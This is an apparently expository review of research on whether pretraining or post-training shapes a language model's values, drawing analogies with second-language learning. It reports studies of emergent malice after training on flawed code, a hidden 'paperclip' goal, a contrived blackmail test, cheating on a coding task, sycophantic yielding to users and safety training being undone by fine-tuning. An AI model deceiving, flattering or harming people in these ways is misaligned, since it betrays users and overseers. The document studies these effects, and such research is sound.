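When training included English from the start, negative transfer was only weakly related to how much the first language's syntax differed from that of English. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.37, which could easily be due to chance with 15 languages. When English was introduced in the last quarter of training, the correlation was 0.74, so the model's errors depended more on which language it had learned first.

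The models that started English late also trained on less of it, which might explain why they did worse. Issam and colleagues therefore trained more models on the same unequal amounts of the two languages, but mixed the languages from the beginning. Positive and negative transfer both fell, and negative transfer fell more. So the order of training matters apart from the amount of each language, at least for grammar in small models. This result gives the most support to the view that early exposure has a lasting influence on values, although the models kept training on their first language throughout.

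The team also placed a first-language translation before each pair of English sentences. When the first language was distant from English, as Japanese and Korean are, the translation tended to push the models towards the wrong English sentence, especially if English had been introduced late in training. This looks a little like backsliding, since a reminder of the old language brings out errors. But a translation with its words in random order caused even more errors, so the effect may be partly due to unexpected text.

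Matta and colleagues wanted a model that could write English as a Japanese learner does. They trained Dango, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of Japanese. Their Japanese web text initially contained too much English, and a model trained on the unfiltered text got 92 per cent of English grammar pairs right before the team had tried to teach it English. After they removed longer stretches of English and the worst-affected documents, Dango scored about 65 per cent.

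They then fine-tuned Dango on about 9,000 lessons written by another model. Each lesson explained an English word in Japanese, gave an example sentence with a translation, and commented on the word's usage. They used a third model to identify seven features, such as tense and subject-verb agreement, in Dango's English translations and in essays by human learners. Dango's pattern of errors was closer to that of Japanese learners than the patterns of two comparable models, one trained on the unfiltered corpus and one on several languages.

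The evidence that Dango makes specifically Japanese errors is weaker. Its pattern of errors was slightly closer to that of Korean learners than to that of Japanese learners, which the team attributes to similarities between the two languages. On a measure that also includes the number of errors, it was closer to Thai learners than to Japanese ones, even though Thai is not much like Japanese. As expected, however, Dango was closest to Japanese learners and furthest from Thai learners in how often it used each feature. The seven features did not include articles, although the team noticed article errors when reading the output.

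Web text contains plenty of material about honesty, obedience and AI assistants, so a base model has probably already been trained on most of what post-training will try to teach. An experiment that treats post-training as a model's first exposure to a value could make the same mistake as one that assumes Japanese web text contains no English.

### Late learning and catastrophic forgetting

Constantinescu and colleagues tested whether a second language is harder for a network to learn if training on it starts late. They trained models on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and the same amount of English, with six passes through each text. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start, like a child in a bilingual home. Others trained on the first language, then only on English, like an emigrant who loses all contact with home.

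The late learners did as well in English as the early bilinguals, or slightly better, whereas in people an early start generally leads to better results. Even when the researchers increased training to 48 passes through each text, which gave the first language far more time to become entrenched, the late learners did not fall behind. Learning therefore does not inevitably lead to entrenchment, although it may still do so in people. The researchers suggest that earlier studies found entrenchment because they used tiny networks, which lacked the spare capacity of modern ones.

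Constantinescu and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that English learned late carries more traces of the first language. They kept the amount of English constant and measured overall scores, which can stay the same while the errors change. When they tried more first languages, closeness to English had no clear effect on grammar scores. Training first on the programming language Java helped more than training first on most human languages.

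Once the late learners moved on to the second language, they quickly lost almost everything they had learned of the first. This is catastrophic forgetting, a well-known weakness of neural networks. Each training step adjusts the weights to fit the current text, so if that text is all Finnish, nothing protects the weights that English depended on.

Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely, but they usually stop improving in their second. These networks learned the second language well but lost the first. In that loss they resemble children who were adopted from Korea into France. As adults, the adoptees no longer recognised Korean at all, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

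Two changes to the training prevented most of the loss. If the models kept seeing the first language alongside the second, they retained it. The researchers also tried elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = error on the second language + λ × penalty for changing weights that the first language relies on

A high λ preserved the first language but almost prevented the model from learning the second. With a moderate λ, the second language improved for a while and then levelled off despite further training. This plateau closely resembles fossilization, but the researchers had to build in the rigidity that caused it.

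Ordinary training can produce a milder version of this effect. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, as training goes on. Issam and colleagues kept it constant in their main experiment. When they let it fall, positive transfer to English decreased while negative transfer stayed about the same. So if late training on values has little effect, the cause could be the learning-rate schedule rather than the strength of the earlier values.

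This experiment suggests that early learning is not automatically protected from later training, but it does not show that post-training erases the values a model acquired in pretraining. The experiment's second stage was as large as its first, whereas post-training is far smaller than pretraining. Post-training also uses languages the model already knows, so it rehearses much of what the model learned earlier. A value from pretraining should be most at risk if later training contradicts it and nothing rehearses it. Experiments that insert documents about values at different stages of training can test this.

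A low score also doesn't prove that nothing remains. The losses were smaller on a second set of tests, which allowed the models some further training in the first language, but this might only show that the models could learn again from the new data. To find out whether a value has gone, a researcher could check whether the model relearns it faster than a similar model that never had it.

### Explanations and examples in a grammar book

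The studies above provide little evidence about stated rules. Dango's lessons contained explanations as well as examples, and nobody trained a version without the explanations. A separate line of work began with the claim that a model could learn to translate Kalamang, a language of Indonesia with almost no written texts, from a single grammar book in its prompt. Because the book is only in the prompt, the model's weights don't change.

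In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the book into its translated examples and its explanations, which were more than four times as long. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the examples, the explanations or the whole book, and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation.

| Material in the prompt | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
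|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Word list only | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| Explanations only | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Examples only | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the examples. Explanations alone were no better than a word list, and adding them to the examples made no difference for translation into English. Adding them seemed to improve translation from English by 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues show that the number of relevant words in the prompt can account for this. When the researchers made the examples clearer with word-by-word glosses, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani.

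Grammatical information helped a little more with tasks about grammar. The researchers replaced the book's explanations with a summary of the language's main features, such as its word order. The summary and the examples together gave the best results at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and at labelling the parts of words, but they beat the examples alone by at most 3 points. This slightly resembles Krashen's monitor, since the rules helped with judging and analysing sentences but did little for producing them.

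Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) later showed, in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, that models can translate from rules alone. They invented pairs of languages and gave models a complete list of formal rules, including the vocabulary, but no example translations. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. Accuracy fell for longer sentences, and it fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language needs.

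Interference was weaker than one might expect. GPT-5 did about as well with English word order as with an order that puts the object first and the subject last, which is found in under one per cent of the world's languages. It had more trouble when the new language marked person and number on verbs and the original did not. A clear rule can apparently override a strong habit, at least while the model has the rule in its context.

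Rules may also help by producing more examples. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, extracted rules from grammar books, had a model use them to write new sentences, and fine-tuned a translator on those sentences. For Kalamang, 75 per cent of their 32 set-ups beat fine-tuning on the book's own examples, but only 16 per cent did for Mandan, a Native American language with very complex words. Every set-up used the rules, so the gains for Kalamang could come just from having more sentences.

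These results are evidence that explanations are not generally a good substitute for examples, but they may understate how much explanations can help a model learn values. A grammar of Kalamang describes words the model has never seen, while a model spec discusses honesty and harm in language the model knows well. Splitting a spec into its principles and its worked examples in the same way would show whether the result holds for values too.

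## The view that early exposure decides a model's values

People who believe early exposure decides a model's values point out that post-training adds less than one per cent to the text the model has already trained on. They think such a small addition can only bring out characters the model has already learned, and that a little more training can undo its effects.

These claims need separate evidence. A model might learn all its possible characters in pretraining and still firmly keep the one that post-training selects.

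### Elasticity and data compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make the most detailed argument that post-training is easy to undo. They derive elasticity, the tendency to return towards pretraining behaviour, from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. A good compression program gives short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. With the best possible code, each token takes up:

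code length in bits = −log₂(probability the model gives the token)

Encoding a token takes one bit if its probability is 1/2 and three bits if it is 1/8. Pretraining and SFT both raise the probability of the training text, so both reduce the number of bits needed to encode it. Ji and colleagues therefore treat all of training as compressing several datasets together.

They arrange the possible texts in a tree that branches at every token, and label each branch with the share of the training text that follows it. A model can learn the tree only to a certain depth, and they assume that larger models reach deeper. When several datasets share the tree, each branch's label is an average weighted by dataset size.

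The pipeline that Tice and colleagues used had 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in SFT, so SFT makes up 0.7 per cent of the pool. Suppose that a rude question gets a polite answer 20 per cent of the time in the earlier text and always in the SFT examples. The pooled share of polite answers is:

0.993 × 20% + 0.007 × 100% ≈ 20.6%

The theorem concerns what happens when a third, much smaller dataset joins the pool, such as a later round of fine-tuning. It assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Under these assumptions, the changes in compression are inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets:

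change on post-training data / change on pretraining data ∝ size of pretraining data / size of post-training data

In the example, the ratio on the right is 550 / 4, or 137.5. If another 40 million tokens changed the code for general text by 0.001 bits per token, the code for the assistant's answers would change by about 0.14 bits. This assumes the constant of proportionality is 1, though the theorem does not fix its value. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

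The theorem supports this ratio better than it supports the direction of the change. Its measure of compression is a fixed baseline minus the code length, so a rise should mean the model compresses the data better. Under the theorem, the measure rises for both datasets, but Ji and colleagues interpret the rise as a deterioration. Their claim that further fine-tuning damages post-training therefore depends on their experiments.

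### Training in reverse

The experiments test for resistance, which is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, which is a post-trained model's tendency to return to that behaviour quickly.

To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and saved copies a third of the way through, two thirds through and at the end. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower loss (prediction error) in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 0.096 (0.227 against 0.323) to 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is fairly weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, because an early copy's answers might be easier to predict.

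To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and then levelled off. The pattern also appeared when the negative reviews came first, so it doesn't arise just because bad behaviour is easier to learn.

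Rebound increased with model size across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also increased with pretraining across snapshots of the small model TinyLlama taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama result matters most for the early-exposure view, because the amount of pretraining varied while the fine-tuning stayed the same. But a more capable model may learn faster from any examples, including the negative ones, and so lose its good behaviour faster even if it has no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour.

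Fine-tuning on unrelated data is a better test because it doesn't directly train the model against what it learned earlier. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models to answer safely and then fine-tuned them on general instructions. The models became less safe. At the same level of safety, those whose safe answers had followed a narrow template declined faster.

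This supports rebound, but Huang and colleagues explain it without referring to the size of pretraining. In the simplest case, where training on one answer leaves the probability of similar answers alone, their formula is:

rebound = −(share of safe answers × their concentration) + (share of unsafe answers × their concentration)

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities within each group of answers. It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0.1 if it divides its answers equally among ten. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's answers are safe and identical, and the rest are unsafe and divided equally among ten. The rebound is −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If the safe answers are also divided equally among ten, the rebound shrinks to −0.08. The formula applies to rebounds towards safe behaviour as well as away from it, and models trained to misbehave recovered after a few steps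 of benign training.

They also found that post-training can leave traces after its visible effect has gone. They trained models on safe answers for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the models' scores were back near the baseline, and then reintroduced the safe answers. Models that had received more of the original safety training relearned the safe answers faster. A pull towards pretraining cannot explain the difference on its own, because all the models had returned to roughly the same score. Safety training may therefore still have some effect on a model even if it is easy to override.

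Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, extended the idea of elasticity to individual training examples. They measured each example's gradient, which is roughly how strongly it pushes the model's weights to change. They then fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless examples, selecting either those with the largest gradients, those with gradients nearest the median, or a random set.

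| Examples used for fine-tuning | Harmful requests that succeeded, Qwen | Harmful requests that succeeded, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Median gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on examples with large gradients also left the models' answers closer to those of the pretrained versions. This is consistent with elasticity, but these examples were often questions with very short answers, unlike an assistant's wordy style. The damage may therefore come from the difference in format. When Bach and colleagues checked whether the gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights, they found only modest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.41, in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers.

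### Values inherited by reward models

Pretraining can also affect post-training through the reward model, which scores the answers of the model being trained. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. If the reward model keeps values from its own pretraining, it may pass them on to the model whose answers it scores.

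*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43, a little under medium.

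The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B base models, before any post-training. To compare more sizes, the researchers used a score that combines how much two models disagree about a word with how likely they are to use it:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.2 and Llama gives it 0.6, the score is 0.4 × 1.10, or 0.44. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. These larger comparisons used post-trained models, and post-training may have contributed to the gap.

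Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it, but did not close the gap between models based on Qwen and those based on Llama or Gemma. A large gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another group had trained on over 630,000 pairs, using a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

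This is good evidence that base models differ in values and that the differences can survive some later training, but not that the amount of pretraining makes them permanent. The researchers cut off their training texts at 1,024 tokens, so 100,000 pairs contain at most about 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of any modern pretraining corpus. The study also tested one-word answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" may not affect how a model treats a user who wants to be left alone.

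### Characters learned in pretraining

Even if post-training has a large effect, it may only select among characters that a model learned earlier. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea, which it credits to many earlier writers. To predict a novel or a forum argument, a model has to predict how different people behave, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary of the article, also titled *The persona selection model*, adds that these refinements stay roughly within the space of existing personas.

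A simpler task shows a similar result. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) examines how models pick random numbers. A base model can favour very different numbers depending on the prompt. SFT collapses this variety onto one pattern that the base model already had. RL then changes the probabilities, but the most likely numbers mostly stay the same.

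According to the persona account, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This would explain why models trained to write code with hidden security flaws have later expressed a wish to harm people. It would also explain why this doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for flawed code, since a helpful character would also write flawed code if asked.

The strictest form of the persona account treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence. Suppose a base model favours a careful programmer over a saboteur by 100 to 1, and the saboteur is ten times as likely to write flawed code. Two flawed examples make the odds even, and a third makes the saboteur ten times as likely as the programmer. Marks and colleagues think this form is somewhat too strong, but it shows that the persona account doesn't need the argument from size, because a few examples can have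 a large effect if they distinguish one character from another. On this account, pretraining determines which characters are available and which traits go together, while post-training determines which character the user meets. All of this is compatible with the rival view that post-training decides a model's values.

Some of the evidence for the account comes from behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. This suggests that the model draws on such writing when it has to supply a goal, but not that it values paperclips. Studies of models' internals are stronger evidence. In one, a model trained on flawed code became malicious more generally, and the feature that most strongly controlled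 this change also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues caution that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make them seem more important than they are.

Another experiment suggests that post-training can change a model's predictions even when the model is continuing a user's words instead of answering as the Assistant. The researchers wrote a user's message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and had the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its base model showed no such preference in this kind of test.

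Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Networks can learn chess and Go from scratch through RL, with no characters to copy, so long enough post-training might also give a language model goals that belong to no persona. Post-training grew much larger during 2025, and they had not noticed their account becoming less accurate, but they think it might in the future.

### Raising a model on its values

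If the available characters come from pretraining, a developer might try to put the right character there from the start. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose this in *From Model Training to Model Raising* and compare current post-training to putting lipstick on a pig. They would rewrite the whole corpus as the experience of a single "I". The model would train on an account by someone reading *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text. Facts would come with a context that conveys values. For example, a kind grandfather who cares about the woods might give a lesson on forestry.

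The narrator would also take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to hard dilemmas in medicine or law. All of it would reflect the chosen values from the first token, in the hope that removing those values later would also damage the model's knowledge and skills.

Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to choose values at the outset, and that the finished model would be harder to adapt to other purposes. They do not test the proposal. Tice and colleagues ran a relevant experiment in which they varied how pretraining text portrays AI, but they changed much less of the corpus than the proposal would.

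The plan also relies on ordinary post-training, which Aydin and colleagues criticise. Rewriting that much text would require an existing model as the teacher, and that model would have got its values from post-training. Aydin and colleagues reply that these values only need to hold while nobody is attacking the teacher, which is reasonable. But if the values are good enough for rewriting an entire corpus, post-training must have had a considerable effect on what the teacher writes.

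### Why token counts are a poor guide

The elasticity theorem treats all the data as one pool, with no order and no learning rate. In actual training, each step slightly changes the weights left by earlier steps. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use a formula for how much each update contributes to the final weights:

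contribution of step i = aᵢ × (1 − aᵢ₊₁) × (1 − aᵢ₊₂) × … × (1 − a at the last step)

Here a is the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. Suppose each step uses 4 million tokens. The pipeline in the earlier example then has 137,500 steps before post-training and 1,000 steps of SFT. If a is always 0.0001, the last 1,000 steps contribute 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent, which is 13 times their share of the tokens. If the learning rate is a hundred times lower during SFT, they contribute only about 0.1 per cent. The token ratio is 137.5 in both cases, so it does not reflect this large difference, although a contribution to the weights is not the same as an influence on behaviour.

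Data that comes last in training doesn't always have an advantage either. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, and placed 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of training each time. When the learning rate fell sharply after 70 per cent of training, the models learned most from this text if it came before the drop. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mentions early experiments with a gradually falling learning rate, in which target data worked better when spread throughout training than when placed at the end.

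The order of training can also have a lasting effect on a model's internal activity. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn, then on all six mixed together for 30 passes. The model's internal activity still reflected the original order, which would not happen if only the total amount of each dataset mattered.

Some evidence suggests that early data can hinder later learning. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and then mostly on English. These models were worse at predicting English than models trained on English from the start, but the latter had also seen more English. That difference matters less because, as Harwani and Zheng observe, each half of training was largely long enough for learning to level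 off. Still, Constantinescu and colleagues gave their early and late learners equal amounts of English and found no such disadvantage.

Harwani and Zheng found that in small image-recognition networks, the harm from early data almost disappeared as the networks grew, whereas Ji and colleagues found more rebound in larger models. These results are compatible because Harwani and Zheng measured how well a network learns later data, while Ji and colleagues measured how fast a model loses what it learned. But they make it hard to claim that early training generally has a more lasting effect on larger models.

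The pooled average also implies that SFT in the earlier example raises the share of polite answers only from 20 per cent to about 21, while real fine-tuning can change a model's answers drastically. A good defence of the theorem is that chats with an assistant have a distinctive layout, so most of the training text that begins like one comes from post-training. But the ratio of 550 to 4 would then no longer be the relevant one, because the amount of text that resembles the situation would matter more than the total, and recipes and football reports would hardly count.

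### The resemblance to Krashen's position

The early-exposure view resembles Krashen's claim that studied rules only help people check what they say and never turn into fluency. On both accounts, a large body of untaught experience produces the behaviour, and later teaching only helps to check it. Aydin and colleagues come close to Krashen when they observe that children can become decent people without being able to recite any rules. But the grandfather they imagine tells a child that people will be kind to those who are kind, which is a stated rule.

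The analogy fails because Krashen distinguishes between ways of learning, whatever the learner's age. A forty-year-old can acquire Spanish by understanding enough messages in it. Most post-training also uses examples, ratings or scores rather than stated rules, so it is closer to what Krashen calls acquisition than to a grammar lesson. If his position applied to models, thousands of late demonstrations of honesty could change a model's ordinary behaviour, but documents explaining honesty could not. This is almost the opposite of the claim that post-training is superficial because it comes late.

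Krashen's monitor also needs time, whereas a post-trained model can refuse a request in its first few words. Rebound, as Ji and colleagues measure it, requires further training that changes the weights, while a language learner can backslide just from being nervous. A closer parallel would be a model that, with no change to its weights, behaves well when it can reason before answering and returns to its pretraining habits when it has to answer at once.

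## The view that post-training decides a model's values

If post-training decides a model's values, models with the same base but different post-training should favour different answers, and researchers should be able to trace those differences to the post-training data. Several groups have looked for such differences by testing checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training.

### How fine-tuning data sets a model's stances

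In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and fine-tuned them on two popular datasets. WildChat contains about 256,000 examples from real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains about 47,000 machine-written tasks with answers. Developers use both mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and neither is meant to teach particular values.

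The researchers tested each checkpoint on 550 questions about eleven contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. When two of them checked 100 answers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent. They call a change in these averages a drift:

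drift = average probability of a stance at the end of a stage − average probability at the start

When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, the share of its answers about immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points (a drift of 0.38) within about 9 per cent of the training steps. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, neutrality rose by only 1 point, while support for immigration rose by 15 points.

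The models' stances matched those in their training data. About 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. The other models and topics showed the same general pattern.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning data can determine a model's stances, because the two versions of each model had identical pretraining. Llama and Qwen models, which had different pretraining, also moved in similar directions when fine-tuned on the same data. The measured size of each drift is less reliable, because base models often don't answer questions properly, so part of the change may come from learning to answer at all. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of the study, so they can't say how much it contributes.

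The neutrality in WildChat probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers and was known for declining to take sides. A developer who uses WildChat to teach a model to follow instructions may therefore unintentionally pass on GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid giving opinions.

SFT also seems to account for most of post-training's effect on values in at least one family of commercial models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) applied SFT but no RL to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, 50,000 real user prompts, and a programming task that the model could cheat on. The SFT-only models behaved much like the released ones.

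The team had not expected this result and does not claim that it holds for other model families. It suggests that Gemini's safety behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT combined, with little added by RL, but it does not separate the effects of the first two stages. It is therefore consistent with the view that early exposure decides a model's values.

Tracing a trait to particular examples is harder than tracing it to a training stage. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. A model can evidently pick up some traits from examples that don't obviously display them, even though the overall mix of stances in a dataset may predict well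 how it will discuss immigration.

### When preference optimization changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models on two standard sets of preferred and rejected answers, using DPO, SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO), and PPO (a form of RL that uses a reward model). They conclude that this stage changed the models' values very little. That is true of most of their results, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, more than the 0.15 by which SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration.

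A simple explanation for the small drifts is that the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. If two answers both support immigration and people prefer the shorter one, the model learns to write shorter answers.

To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The results for immigration, in the smallest Llama, depended on the method:

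| Method | Supporting answers preferred | Opposing answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | No change in support | Support fell by only 0.02 |
| SimPO | Support rose by 0.15 | Smaller and slower changes than with DPO |
| DPO | Support rose strongly | The model moved part of the way, but opposition did not become its main stance |

Preference optimization can therefore change a model's values if the answers clearly differ in values and the method allows it. PPO changed little because it includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. In simplified form, it tries to maximise:

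reward − β × distance from the fine-tuned model

When the researchers lowered β, the stances moved further. The values from SFT therefore survived PPO partly because the method limited how much they could change, so their survival is weak evidence of how firmly established they were.

DPO's partial success is harder to reconcile with the view that post-training decides a model's values. DPO measures changes against the fine-tuned model, and it was better at strengthening a stance the model already had than at installing one it rarely expressed. SFT and DPO are both stages of post-training, but pretraining could limit SFT in a similar way. SFT changed the base models' stances quickly, though, so any such limit was not very strict for these topics. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trains models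 on controlled mixtures of opinions, compares five sequences of stages.

### Which questions a model gives way on

An average stance can hide a lot of variation between questions. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined this variation in sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user without new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 checkpoints from pretraining. A lineage is the path from a model's early pretraining to its released version.

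Each trial begins with a short moral story. In one, the narrator put peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first answer themselves, running every story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable". Every checkpoint therefore starts from the same answers, so a change in sycophancy during training can't simply reflect a change in the answers the models had to defend.

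Next, the user disagrees, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. Finally, the model gives a second verdict, which the researchers read from the probabilities of the two possible words.

The neutral remark is necessary because models often abandon a planted verdict for no reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 46 per cent of the time after the neutral remark. Huang and Cai therefore measure how much a model yields as:

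yielding = rate of changed verdicts after disagreement − rate after the neutral remark

For this checkpoint, yielding was 0.24, so the model changed its verdict about 70 per cent of the time when the user disagreed. Without the control, all of those changes would have looked like sycophancy.

By this measure, most lineages already yielded to users before post-training. Olmo 3's score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon (3.7 billion parameters) yielded from the first checkpoint tested. Apertus (8 billion parameters) was an exception. Its score stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

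Post-training then sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it, typically by about 0.11. These results are evidence against the common belief that models become sycophantic because post-training rewards agreement. They fit the early-exposure view better, although the Olmo result suggests that the source is instruction data in midtraining rather than ordinary web text.

Two models can yield to disagreement equally often but on different stories. If each gives way on 60 of 240 stories, they might have none of those 60 in common. Two assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B, Hermes 3 and Meta's own, differed in this way on the story about the peanuts. Disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 per cent for Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 per cent for Meta's assistant.

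To find out when such a pattern forms, Huang and Cai tried to predict each released model's pattern from earlier checkpoints. A model may waver on some stories whether or not anyone disagrees, so they first made a prediction from each checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the checkpoint's own pattern of yielding, and calculated how much this improved the prediction for stories they had held back:

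share of remaining error removed = 1 − (error with the pattern / error without it)

If the first prediction has an error of 100 and adding the pattern reduces it to 15, the pattern has removed 85 per cent of the remaining error. The table gives the results for Tülu 3 8B, another assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, when a user states the opposite opinion.

| Model used to predict Tülu 3 8B's pattern | Remaining error removed |
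|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the shared base model | 3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 44% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 85% |
| Meta's assistant, a sibling from the same base | 19% |

Only a final round of RL separates the DPO checkpoint from the released model, so the 85 per cent is unsurprising on its own. The low figures for the base model and the sibling are more informative. If pretraining had fixed which stories the model would give way on, the base model should have predicted them well, and two assistants from the same base should have resembled each other. Across six released models with both SFT and DPO, the base model removed at most 15 per cent of the remaining error and the best sibling at most 44 per cent, while each model's own DPO checkpoint removed at least 85 per cent.

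The difference matters to anyone checking a model for weaknesses. For the larger Tülu 3 70B, the researchers listed the fifth of stories on which the released model was most sensitive to disagreement. A list made from the released model's own DPO checkpoint was 90 per cent correct and one made from a sibling model was 50 per cent correct, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

The 3 per cent figure understates pretraining's influence because it excludes what the unpressured answers already predicted. In some lineages, a pretraining checkpoint's unpressured answers could explain 30 to 45 per cent of the variation in the released model's pattern. Some stories are probably harder to judge, and a model may waver on them at every stage.

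The result also depends on the kind of post-training. Five versions of Olmo 3 went from pretraining to RL without SFT or DPO. For these, the base model removed between 33 and 94 per cent of the remaining error. The figure was highest for a version trained on mathematics, as one would expect if RL on mathematics does little to change a model's moral judgments. The finding therefore applies mainly to SFT and DPO.

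Huang and Cai used public checkpoints, which differ in data, method and length of training at once, so they can show when the pattern formed but not which of these factors caused it. Their test covers only English questions with two possible answers.

### How far instruction tuning turns a value profile

Zhang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions across a much broader set of values. They gave the models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, and converted the answers into scores for ten values, including power, tradition and benevolence. They then used a method called UMAP to plot each set of scores on a two-dimensional map, where similar sets lie close together. The map also includes about 95,000 human respondents.

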